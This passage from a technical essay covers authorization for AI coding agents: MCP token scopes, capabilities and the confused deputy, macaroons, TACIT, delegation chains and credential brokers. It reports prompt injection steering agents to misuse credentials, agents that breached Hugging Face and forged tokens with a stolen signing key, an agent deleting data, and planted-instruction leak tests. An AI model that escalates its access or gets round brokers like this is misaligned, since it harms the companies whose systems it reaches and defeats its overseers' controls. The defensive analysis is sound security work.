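| The authorization server replaces refresh tokens as clients use them | Mandatory for clients that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a user's machine |
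| Access tokens are short-lived | Recommended |
| The client requests only the scopes it needs | Recommended |
| Tokens work only for the holder of a key | Not in the core rules, which use bearer tokens |

MCP therefore sets strict limits on where a token works and much looser ones on how long it lasts and how much it allows. That makes sense for a standard that has to suit thousands of different tools, since no common rule could specify the right scope for all of them. But it means an agent can comply fully with MCP and still hold a powerful token for a long time. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. Under MCP, that list is meant to be minimal, but how much access the client requests depends on how carefully the provider wrote it.

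### Work on standards for agents

OAuth, token exchange, audience restriction and DPoP are finished standards designed for ordinary software. Work on identity for agents is at an earlier stage. NIST opened its project in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Among other things, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST in response to a related request that current practice with agents frequently violates basic security principles.

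The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. At that point, the project to demonstrate identification and authorization for agents was still being planned. A second NIST blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), had appeared two weeks earlier. NIST has made more progress on tokens in general. On 15 September, it finalised its guidelines on protecting them from misuse, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA (NIST, 2026).

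The IETF has many proposals and little agreement so far. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman counts more than 20 individual submissions on agent identity and authorization, including Hartman's own, and three working groups. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so the number shows interest more than progress. Two of the proposals are directly relevant to the coding agent. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of the original request from one service to the next, so that each could receive less authority than the one before. ID-JAG would let a company's login server vouch for an employee to an outside service. The company's administrators would then decide what the agent could access, and the employee would no longer have to approve each connection in a browser. As Posta notes, both the login server and the outside service have to support ID-JAG, and few do yet.

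### How much an agent can do before a token expires

Short-lived tokens commonly last fifteen minutes. People can't do much damage in that time without a plan, but agents work faster. The July intrusion at Hugging Face gives some idea of how much faster. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over 107.8 hours, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or 2.7 actions a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day and shows that the busiest was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 5.3 a minute.

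The number of actions possible during a token's lifetime is the action rate multiplied by that lifetime. The last column below is based on a nine-second deletion, like the one an agent carried out with an over-broad token at the software company PocketOS.

| Token lifetime | Actions at the average rate | Actions at the busiest day's rate | Nine-second deletions, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
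| 1 hour | 163 | 320 | 400 |
| 15 minutes | 41 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The 17,600 actions cover the whole four and a half days of the intrusion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The two and a half days mentioned in some accounts include only the time spent inside Hugging Face's own systems. The rates are for the whole campaign, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that many agents had coordinated the attack, so a single agent with a single token might well be slower. However, the true rates may be higher, because the timeline includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

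These uncertainties hardly affect the conclusion, because one action can be enough to cause harm. At the busiest day's rate, a token would have to expire in about 11 seconds to limit an agent to a single action. Even then, that action might be a deletion, and the agent would need a new token for almost everything it did.

Expiry is much more useful after a breach. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A company has to know which credentials a thief may have copied before it can cancel them, whereas a short-lived token stops working even if nobody notices the theft. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) observes that many agents finish within minutes while their credentials remain valid for fifteen, and proposes that credentials expire when the task ends. If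 the bug fix takes four minutes, that removes eleven minutes in which a stolen token would still work.

### An agent that can renew its token

All of this assumes that expiry ends the agent's access. An agent that holds a refresh token can get a new access token whenever the old one expires, and so can a thief who copies the refresh token. The fifteen-minute limit then applies only to a thief who copied the access token alone.

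Under MCP's rule on replacing refresh tokens, each token works once, and the authorization server then issues a new one. If a thief and the agent both try to use the same token, the server receives it twice and can cancel the whole series. This is a good way to detect theft, but it can't detect a misled agent, which renews its access in the normal way.

The fix is to keep the agent from renewing its own access tokens. A separate program holds the refresh token and requests a new access token only while the task is open. The company can then stop the agent at each renewal, as long as something other than the agent decides when the task is over. The authorization server's signing key needs even more protection, because anyone who has it can issue tokens without anyone's approval, as the agents in the July intrusion did after stealing a signing key from Hugging Face.

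### A service with only broad scopes

A token's scope can't be narrower than the service allows. Suppose the company that hosts the test server offers a single scope, "manage servers", which covers deploying, stopping and deleting every server in the account. The authorization server can make the token expire in a minute and bind it to a key, but it can't create a scope that the hosting service doesn't recognise. Token exchange has the same limit.

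Fisher and Galluzzo describe this as an old problem that agents make worse, since an agent with broad access may try tools and data that nobody expected it to use. One solution is Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that replaces short scope names with a structured description. The agent's software could then request permission to deploy one named branch to one named server. However, the hosting service would have to support such descriptions, and the developer can't make it do so.

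Until it does, the most practical remedy is to reduce what the broad scope covers. The company can open a separate hosting account that contains only the test server. The "Manage servers" scope still allows deletion, but the agent can't delete anything customers use. This works well for servers but less well for things that have to stay together, such as a single customer database. For those, the company needs a separate program that holds the broad token and accepts only narrow requests.

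### A task with unknown needs

Suppose the agent discovers halfway through the bug fix that the fault is in another project's code library. It now needs to change code that its token doesn't cover, and the developer couldn't have known this when the job began. CaMeL has the same problem when it settles on a plan before seeing any data. Hartman regards this unpredictability as a basic difference between agents and human users, whose access needs stay much the same from day to day. A company with fixed permissions has to choose between an agent that often gets stuck and one that has far more access than most jobs require.

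MCP supports step-up authorization, which lets an agent start with a narrowly scoped token and get more scopes when a request requires them. If the token's scope is too small, the server refuses the request and lists the scopes required. The client then requests a new token from the authorization server, with those scopes added to all the ones it had already requested.

However, the token's scope only grows. The client keeps earlier scopes in case it needs them again, and the procedure has no step for giving one up. By the end of a long job, the token may cover everything the agent needed at any point, making it nearly as broad as the token the company was trying to avoid. A client could avoid this by requesting a separate token for the extra permission, using it once and letting it expire.

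Someone also has to decide whether the agent should get the extra scope. A step-up request shows only that the agent tried to do something, and a misled agent would make the same request as one with a good reason. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that MCP's step-up deals only with scopes and doesn't confirm that a person is present. Companies can require a person's approval for each increase, but Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. A fixed rule is probably better for small, predictable increases. For example, a company might automatically let the agent read any of the company's code libraries but require a person's approval to change one.

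### Anthropic's objection to relying on scope

Anthropic raises a more fundamental objection in *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article about its hosted agent service. In an early design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic argues that the obvious fix, narrowing the credentials, "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". That assumption may stop being true as models become more able. The company instead moved the tokens to where the code couldn't reach them.

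A service will refuse a delete request made with a read-only token, however clever the agent is, but a token's scope may not limit what the agent can achieve indirectly. Suppose the coding agent's token allows it only to upload a branch. If the company's test system automatically runs the code in every new branch and holds the cloud key, then permission to upload a branch is in effect permission to use the key. The developer who chose the scope may never have thought of this. A more able agent is more likely to find such a route, so the same token can become more dangerous as agents improve. Fisher and Galluzzo likewise warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential to gain more access.

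Anthropic's article also mentions that an attacker who obtained the tokens in its early design could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. This is a stronger reason to hide such tokens than to distrust narrow ones, because a token that can start an unrestricted session isn't narrow in practice.

A narrow scope limits the damage when something else has failed. Hartman describes an agent that monitors a company's cloud systems. It reads performance figures, queries a database, opens a ticket if something looks wrong and alerts the staff. With ordinary credentials, anyone who takes control of the agent gets access to all four services. In Hartman's design, the agent requests a separate token for each step, and the one for performance figures is read-only and lasts 60 seconds. An attacker who takes control during that step has at most a minute to read performance figures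 and, Hartman adds, can't move on to the database because the agent has no credential for it yet.

That is true of someone who steals the token and leaves. An attacker who still controls the agent can have it request the database token next, and the request may look normal because querying the database is part of the agent's job. The attacker can therefore get any token the agent is allowed to request, not just use the one it already holds. In Hartman's example the attacker is still limited, because the agent can't obtain a token for changing the company's servers.

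A token's scope needs to be limited even when the token is hidden from the agent. In Anthropic's repaired design, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential and makes the call for the agent. As with any privilege separation, this protects little if the proxy forwards every request. The design also uses a separate access token for each code repository, so misuse of one would not affect the others. When a company decides what each token allows, it also has to consider what other programs will do in response to those actions.

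## Capabilities and the confused deputy

During the bug fix, the coding agent may hold several tokens, each with a sensible scope. Text in a stranger's bug report can still lead it to use one of them on the wrong resource. Capability-based security reduces this risk by tying the name of a resource to the permission to use it, so a program can't act on a resource merely because somebody has mentioned it.

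### What a capability is

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which describes a design for an operating system that runs several programs at once. They wanted one mechanism for sharing, protection, debugging and the naming of objects, according to the chapter *Early Capability Architectures*. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running program. The program can use the entries on its list but can't write new ones.

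Most operating systems use access-control lists instead. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or change it. When a program asks to open a file by name, the operating system checks whether the account the program is running under is on that list. Access therefore depends on the caller's identity rather than on a capability that the caller presents.

A program on a list-based system has ambient authority, meaning it can use any of its account's permissions just by naming a resource, without choosing which permission to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare this to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for the right people. A coding agent that a developer launches on their own machine has ambient authority over every file in the developer's home folder.

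Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities differ in how programs name resources and how permissions change over time. Textbooks often treat the two as equivalent because both can be read from a table with a row for each user and a column for each resource, where an access-control list is a column and a list of capabilities is a row. That table leaves out both differences. An access-control list also needs a name for everyone on it, so in practice list-based systems assign permissions to accounts, and every program a person starts gets all of that person's permissions. A capability system can give each running program its own set of permissions, which suits agents because they may start a helper for a few minutes and then discard it.

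"Capability" has two other common meanings in work on agents. CaMeL uses the word for its labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, describes these labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. Holding a labelled value doesn't give a program access to anything. AI researchers also use "capabilities" for what a model is able to do, such as writing code or finding security flaws. A highly able model that held no capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense would be unable to open any files.

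### Hardy's compiler

The standard argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the accident, which happened about eleven years before the paper was published. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to write debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write the statistics file, Tymshare's staff had given the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

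The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. The accident took four steps:

1. A user who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name for the debugging file.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX. It could, because of the license.
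4. The compiler wrote its debugging information over the billing records.

The third step went wrong because the file name came from the user and the permission came from the compiler. Nobody checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file, and nothing in the request showed that the user had chosen that file. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both Tymshare and the user and had no way to indicate which party's authority each write should use.

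Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse just (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until someone other than its programmers granted the license.

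Tymshare's engineers then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This worked for the compiler, but some programs needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. The rules for opening a file were already growing more complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the same job goes differently:

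1. Tymshare's staff give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX.
2. A user who wants debugging information passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it.
3. The compiler writes its statistics using the first capability and the debugging information using the second.

The user has no capability for the billing file, so they can't pass one to the compiler. Typing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. The compiler also doesn't need a rule about which files are sensitive, and it stays safe when someone adds another sensitive file to the directory.

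Even with capabilities, a badly written compiler could mix up the two it holds and write debugging information over the statistics. Miller and colleagues add that a program that tries each of its capabilities until one works is at risk of confusion even without ambient authority. To be safe, the program has to keep track of what each capability is for.

### An agent as the deputy

A coding agent is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It acts for the developer, whose credentials it holds, but it accepts resource names and requests from anyone whose text it reads. If a bug report mentions the customer database, the agent may query that database with the developer's password. The database checks the password and allows the query because the developer has permission to read the records, even though someone else chose the resource, as at Tymshare.

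*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". But The Record, a security news site, reports the agency's view that the traditional ways of fixing confused deputies don't apply to language models.

That is true of half of Hardy's repair. The compiler keeps its two capabilities apart because its code uses each one in a fixed place. A model has no such fixed places, and nobody can yet rely on it to use each capability only for its intended purpose. If it holds one capability for the bug tracker and another for the customer database, a sentence in a bug report may lead it to use the database capability while it is working on the bug tracker.

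The other half doesn't depend on the deputy's judgement. A stranger can write the name of the database in a bug report but can't put a capability for it there. If the software that starts the agent gives it only the capabilities for this job, mentioning anything else doesn't give the agent access to it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft standard for agents, makes the same distinction. Under the draft, nobody can steer an agent outside the authority its token carries, but if the token covers several resources, someone can still steer the agent among them.

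An agent should therefore hold very few capabilities at any one time. One way to do this is to divide the job among helpers and give each only the capabilities it needs for its part.

Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities to their older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Agents face this danger because most of them run on ordinary operating systems. A narrow capability for the test server doesn't restrict an agent that can also open the developer's settings file by name and find a cloud key there.

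### Adding restrictions with macaroons

Dividing a job among helpers requires a way to pass on part of an authority. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code for any message, but someone who has only a message and its code can't recover the key or compute the code for a different message.

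To issue a macaroon, a service picks an identifier and computes the first signature with a secret key K that never leaves the service. Each added restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, restriction 2)

The macaroon consists of the identifier, the restrictions in order, and only the latest signature. To check it, the service repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with the signature it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

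Anyone who holds the macaroon with s₂ can add a third restriction, because that takes only s₂ and the new text. To remove the second restriction, they would need s₁. They can't recover s₁ from s₂, because s₁ is the key that produced s₂ and HMAC doesn't allow anyone to work back from a code to its key. They can't compute s₁ from the beginning either, because they don't have K or s₀. Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt's formal study, *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), produced complete security proofs for three versions of the method.

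Suppose a planner has a macaroon for all of a project's files, with the identifier "job 71". At 10:00 it wants a helper agent to look through the test logs. The software around the planner adds three restrictions:

s₀ = HMAC(K, "job 71")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = read")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "folder = test-logs")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 10:10")

The helper receives the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃. The file service took no part in this and learns of the helper only when the first request arrives. It would respond to different requests as follows:

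| The helper's request | Response |
|---|---|
| Read a log at 10:04 | Allowed |
| Change a log at 10:05 | Refused, because the macaroon allows only reading |
| Read the source code at 10:06 | Refused, because it is in another folder |
| Read a log at 10:12 | Refused, because the time is up |
| Read a log at 10:12, after deleting the time restriction | Refused, because the service computes s₂ and the helper can send only s₃ |
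| Read a log at 10:12, after adding "time < 11:00" | Refused, because the new signature is valid but the older time limit still applies |

The helper can pass on even less. By computing HMAC(s₃, "file = run-7"), it could give another agent ten-minute access to a single log.

These restrictions bind the helper only if it never sees an earlier signature. The planner's own macaroon remains valid, so if the planner copies s₀ into its message to the helper, the helper can ignore every restriction. Ordinary software should therefore calculate the signatures and keep them out of the text that the models exchange.

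A macaroon can also include a restriction that another service has to confirm. For example, the planner's software could require the company's bug tracker to confirm that a bug is still open. The planner's software creates a new key and encrypts one copy for the tracker and another for the file service. If the bug is open, the tracker issues a second macaroon signed with that key, which might last only a few seconds. The helper sends both macaroons to the file service, which doesn't need any connection to the tracker. Once someone closes the bug, the tracker stops issuing the second macaroon and the helper loses access.

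Such short lifetimes are practical because HMAC is fast. On the server Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and a common kind of public-key signature took 458. With HMAC, however, only a service that has K can check a macaroon, and the service can't share K widely because anyone who has it can also create unrestricted macaroons.

### Revocation, confinement and leaked tokens

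Some critics have thought poorly of capabilities, mainly because they believed that nobody could revoke one or control who received it. Miller and colleagues argue that both beliefs are myths, but their arguments rely on more than an unforgeable reference that any holder can use.

A developer can give an agent access to the test server and still be able to revoke it later. The developer's software creates a small forwarding program that passes messages to the server, and gives the agent a capability for the forwarder. The developer keeps a second capability that switches the forwarder off. Once it is off, the agent still has its capability but can't use it to reach the server, and neither can any helper the agent passed it to. David Redell described this method in 1974.

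This works only if a program can stand in for a resource, so that the agent can use the forwarder exactly as it would use the server. Miller and colleagues call this property composability. Capabilities that work like physical keys, each fitting one lock, don't have it.

The belief about confinement goes back to a 1984 argument by Earl Boebert. In his example, a secret program may read public files but must not write to them, in case it leaks something. A public program with a capability to write to a public file stores a copy of that capability in the file. The secret program reads the file, gets the capability and can now write secrets where anyone can see them.

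Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but point out that it assumes programs can store a capability anywhere they can store data. Most capability systems treat the two differently, so permission to read a file's data doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it. In these systems, a program also needs a capability for another program before it can pass capabilities to it. If no capabilities connect two groups of programs, none can pass between them. Later work formally verified that a system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce confinement.

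A token is different because it is just a string of characters. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's argument holds for any system that can't tell capabilities from data, and that both "myths" are true of capabilities that work like copyable keys. Most tokens that agents use, including macaroons, work this way. If a macaroon appears in an agent's conversation, the model can repeat it in a pull request, and anyone who reads the pull request can use the macaroon within its restrictions.

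Tokens therefore need other ways to handle revocation and leaks. For revocation, Birgisson and colleagues suggest short lifetimes, confirmation by another service, or a database of valid or cancelled tokens. To limit leaks, a company can bind each token to a key that the holder must have, as DPoP does. It can also keep tokens out of the conversation. The model might then receive only "folder 1", while the software around it holds the macaroon and adds it to the request. This restores the separation between capabilities and data, because "folder 1" is useless to anyone outside the system.

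### Checking an agent's program before it runs

Another way to restore the separation is to have the agent write programs in a language that tracks capabilities. Odersky and colleagues built such a system, TACIT, in a restricted form of the programming language Scala 3. The agent submits a short program instead of making individual tool calls, and the compiler rejects the program before it runs if it could misuse a capability.

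The compiler does this by extending types, the descriptions such as "text" or "number" that programming languages attach to values. In TACIT, a function's type also lists the capabilities it can use. If a function writes to a log file, its type includes that file. If the list is empty, the function can calculate a result but can't write to a file, contact a server or affect anything else.

TACIT uses these empty lists to protect secrets. It wraps the contents of a secret file in a container, lets the agent's program work on them only with functions that have no capabilities, and puts the result back in a container. An agent could count the customers in a secret file, for example, but the compiler would reject a function that also tried to send their names to a website. When the program prints a secret, the user sees it, but the agent's model receives only asterisks. If the agent needs a summary,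 a separate model that the user trusts can write one, and the summary also stays in a container.

Types can also limit how long a capability lasts. For example, a program can request access to a folder for one block of code. If the code tries to save the reference for later use, the compiler rejects the program, because the saved value's type would mention a capability that does not exist outside the block.

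Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a sample software project. They ran 131 trials for each model, 120 with planted instructions and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them.

| Model | Leaks with TACIT's containers | Leaks without them | Ordinary tasks completed with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 | 99.2% / 83.3% |
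| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 | 90.0% / 88.3% |

Without the containers, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials with a malicious user. With them, the results did not depend on the model, as one would expect if the protection comes from the compiler. The test measured only leaks, however, and an agent with a capability to write to a file can still ruin it. On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked all but one attack, with utility in a similar range to CaMeL's.

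Agents performed about as well when they wrote programs in this way. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on simulated customer service with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, a TACIT agent can read a result, including untrusted text, before it decides what to do next. That text may mislead the agent, but any program it writes in response still has to pass the compiler.

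The guarantee doesn't extend to other programs that the code starts. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and also running them in a sandbox. This is a serious limitation for the coding agent, because it has to run the company's tests, and the compiler doesn't check what they do. The guarantee also doesn't cover information leaked through timing, and it depends on the compiler, the TACIT library and the trusted model working correctly. The part of Scala that tracks capabilities is still experimental.

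### Delegation chains that can only narrow

TACIT works inside one system. If the planner, the helper and the file service belong to different companies, they need a token that all of them can check. Macaroons are awkward here because checking one requires the secret key used to create it. Several proposals from 2026 instead use public-key signatures, which anyone can check without being able to create new ones.

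Niyikiza's draft, published in June, is among the most detailed. The first token lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them, and contains the agent's public key. The agent can then create and sign a narrower token for a helper, containing the helper's public key. The new token can't add a tool, loosen a limit on a value or expire later than its parent. When the helper makes a call, it signs the tool's name and the exact values. The component that guards the tool checks every signature and narrowing step, and needs only the first issuer's public key beforehand. OAuth's token exchange, by contrast, requires a request to the authorization server for each new token.

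Neil Madden objected on the OAuth mailing list that the draft loses a useful property of macaroons. Adding a restriction to a macaroon removes the earlier signature, but under the draft the helper receives the whole chain, including the broader tokens above its own. Niki Aimable Niyikiza (2026) replied that a broader token is useless without its holder's private key. That answers the objection as long as agents don't share keys. Anyone who steals the planner's key has the planner's full authority until the planner's token expires.

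Revoking a token before it expires is harder. The draft leaves revocation out and recommends short lifetimes, because a service that checks a chain without contacting anyone can't find out that someone has revoked part of it. *AgentCap* (2026) instead checks every link for revocation each time an agent uses the chain, without relying on earlier results. A company that adopts it can stop a misled helper at once but has to keep the revocation records available to every service.

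The proposals also differ on who narrows the permissions being passed on. Niyikiza's draft leaves this to the token's holder, who may pass on everything it has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires each new grant to be smaller than its parent in at least one respect, such as its purpose, its operations or the places it can send data. The number of further delegations allowed counts as one of those respects and must fall every time, so a planner can meet the requirement while passing on all its other permissions. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure calculates the helper's scope as the overlap between the planner's scope and the limits of the helper's role. This is safer if the planner may be misled, provided someone has defined the roles well.

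Narrowing each token's permissions can't enforce a shared budget. Suppose a company lets a planner spend $50 on test servers, and the planner gives two helpers tokens with a limit of $50 each. Neither token is broader than its parent, but the helpers can spend $100 between them. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) identifies this gap in *AIP* (2026), an agent identity protocol whose tokens carry a spending limit but no running total. Enforcing the shared limit requires keeping that total outside the tokens.

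None of these designs is a settled standard. Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission to the IETF. So is Asor's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a similar draft that is meant to converge with it. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the early proposals agree on narrowing authority at each step, but calls this a shared intuition among a few sources, not a consensus.

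### Permission and judgement

A capability determines which authority a request carries, but not whether using that authority is a good idea. Niyikiza's draft lists poor use of that authority among the threats it doesn't address. An agent can make any call its token allows, in any order and any number of times.

The same applies to delegation. A misled planner can give a helper a properly signed token that lasts one minute and covers only one server, but it may be the wrong server. Every service that checks the delegation chain will still accept the token, because the planner held the authority it passed on.

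Hardy's fix has the same limit. If a billing clerk who may change (SYSX)BILL passes the compiler a capability for it by mistake, the compiler will overwrite the billing records, fully authorized by the clerk.

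## Brokered execution

An agent that holds a token or a capability can misuse it and can often leak it. In brokered execution, the agent holds neither, because the broker attaches the credential and contacts the outside service itself. The broker can also refuse an action that the credential would allow, such as deploying the wrong branch.

### One deployment, step by step

Suppose the coding agent has fixed the bug and is ready to deploy its branch to the test server. A broker holds the cloud key. *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, by Infisical, a company that makes a broker, traces a request to GitHub. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a stricter design. The steps below combine the two.

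1. The agent runs the deployment command as usual. Where the command looks for the cloud key, it finds a placeholder, a string that no outside service accepts. The agent's network settings send the request to the broker.
2. The broker identifies the session. In CapSeal, it learns from the operating system which program is calling, so one agent can't pose as another.
3. The broker checks the request against the rules for that session. These might require the hosting company's address, the "deploy" operation and the name of the test server.
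4. If the request passes, the broker fetches the real key and puts it in place of the placeholder.
5. The broker sends the request to the hosting company, which sees an ordinary request with a valid key.
6. The reply comes back to the broker, which removes any credentials from it and passes the rest to the agent.
7. The broker records the session, the request and the decision in a log.

CapSeal checks each request before the broker uses the key, so the key is never used for a badly formed request. The broker also rejects any login details the agent supplies. In a local test, this process added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

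Filtering the reply matters because some services answer a login request with a new token. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, its documentation on credentials for hosted agents, warns that placeholders are replaced only in outgoing requests, so a token in a reply reaches the agent's sandbox in full. Anthropic advises developers to exchange the login credentials for a token themselves and store it with the other credentials.

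The log has to help investigators without exposing secrets to anyone who steals it. One broker from Infisical logged each request as the agent sent it, with the placeholder instead of the real credential, and recorded credentials by name only. It left out request bodies, so an investigator could see that the agent had contacted the hosting company, but perhaps not which branch it had deployed.

### Vaults, gateways and monitors

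People sometimes use "broker" for other components that protect credentials or restrict agents. They do different jobs:

| Component | What it does | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets vault | Stores the cloud key and releases it to programs that are entitled to it | What those programs then do with the key |
| Network gateway | Decides which addresses the agent's traffic can reach | What the agent does at a permitted address |
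| Monitor | Watches activity and raises an alarm | Actions that finish before anyone responds |
| Broker | Checks a request and uses the key on the agent's behalf | Anything that reaches the service by another route |

A broker usually needs the other three. Infisical describes it as another client of a secrets store, since it has to get the credentials from somewhere. A gateway can close the routes that bypass the broker, and a monitor can spot misuse that the broker's rules allow. Some vaults can sign or encrypt data without releasing the key, which makes them more like brokers. However, Jin and colleagues point out that these vaults are designed on the assumption that the calling program is trustworthy, and an agent that reads bug reports from strangers is not trustworthy.

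Despite its name, OpenSSH's "monitor" is a broker in these terms, because it holds the server's private key and carries out a fixed list of requests.

### Hiding a key doesn't limit its use

Suppose the company's only rule for its broker is to attach the cloud key to any request for the hosting company's address. A misleading bug report then leads the agent to send a request to delete the live server, with the placeholder in it. The broker replaces the placeholder with the key, which the agent never sees, and the hosting company deletes the server.

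*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare that hides credentials in this way. According to the paper, an attacker who takes over the agent gets access to the broker's interface but not to the raw credentials. The broker also limits the number, size and destinations of requests, but those limits would not stop one small deletion request to a permitted address.

Hiding the key is still worthwhile. Unlike a thief with a copied key, an attacker who has only the broker's interface must keep control of the agent, loses access when the session ends, and leaves a record of every request in the log.

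Jin and colleagues treat secrecy and limits on use as separate goals, but their experiment is a good test only of secrecy. When they used a prompt to try to make the agent reveal a key for a web service, two comparison systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, and CapSeal never did. They also tried to make the agent use credentials outside its limits. No system allowed this, including the two without CapSeal's protections, so the result is little evidence that CapSeal's limits work.

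To limit how an agent uses a credential, a broker has to determine what each request would do. CapSeal can restrict an agent to one operation at one address, with a request body in a fixed format. For remote logins, the broker runs an approved command itself. Jin and colleagues rejected having the broker sign logins with the hidden key because the agent would still have had a powerful channel that is hard to restrict.

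Anthropic's broker for Claude Tag, an agent that works in a company's Slack channels, can also refuse some actions. An optional setting blocks requests to create new credentials in Google's cloud, even if the account's own permissions allow them. Without this setting, an agent could use a hidden credential to obtain one that it can see. The setting blocks more than 30 Google services completely, along with any method in other Google services that returns a credential or signature. A company that needs one of the blocked services has to turn the setting off for that connection and rely on Google's permissions.

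A rule that permits a storage service's address limits which service the agent can call, but not whose files it can reach there. According to Anthropic's documentation, all customers of a cloud provider share many of its addresses. The company has to use the cloud account's permissions to limit whose files the agent can reach.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic built Managed Agents, a hosted service, after deciding not to rely on narrow tokens alone, and described its design in April 2026. The service has three main parts. The harness is the software that calls Claude and passes on its tool calls. The sandbox is where Claude's code runs. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and the service stores it outside the harness and the sandbox.

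In the first version, all three shared one container, an isolated environment for running programs. This exposed the credentials to Claude's code, and a session was lost if its container failed. Once the parts were separate, a new harness could read the log and continue from the last event, and Claude could start work before a sandbox existed. The typical wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the longest waits fell by more than 90%. At least in this case, keeping credentials away from the agent's code didn't make the service slower.

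When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy finds the matching credential in a vault and contacts the outside service, so even the harness never has the credential. For code repositories, Anthropic's software originally used the repository's access token while setting up the sandbox, and configured Git so that Claude could upload and download code without handling the token. By June, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the vault also held the tokens for repositories and command-line tools.

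Command-line tools get a placeholder instead of the real secret, as in the deployment above. A developer lists the addresses that should receive the real secret, and any other address gets only the useless placeholder. The developer can also restrict the replacement to a request's headers, where most services expect a key. Anthropic recommends this restriction because agents often build the body of a request from material they are working with. The method fails for programs that use the key in a calculation, such as signing a request, because they would use the placeholder instead.

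OpenAI has a very similar system for its own hosted agents. It keeps two lists of addresses, one for those the sandbox can contact and another for those that receive the secret. Anthropic's service checks the vault periodically during a session, so deleting or replacing a credential takes effect without a restart. In OpenAI's system, changing the vault doesn't affect a sandbox that is already running, so the developer has to stop the session separately to withdraw a credential from it.

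Both systems supply the secret or withhold it based on the address, so developers still need a token with narrow permissions, or a tool that can only deploy, to limit what an agent can do there. OpenAI, for example, lets developers specify which of an MCP server's tools an agent may call.

### An IETF draft that splits the broker

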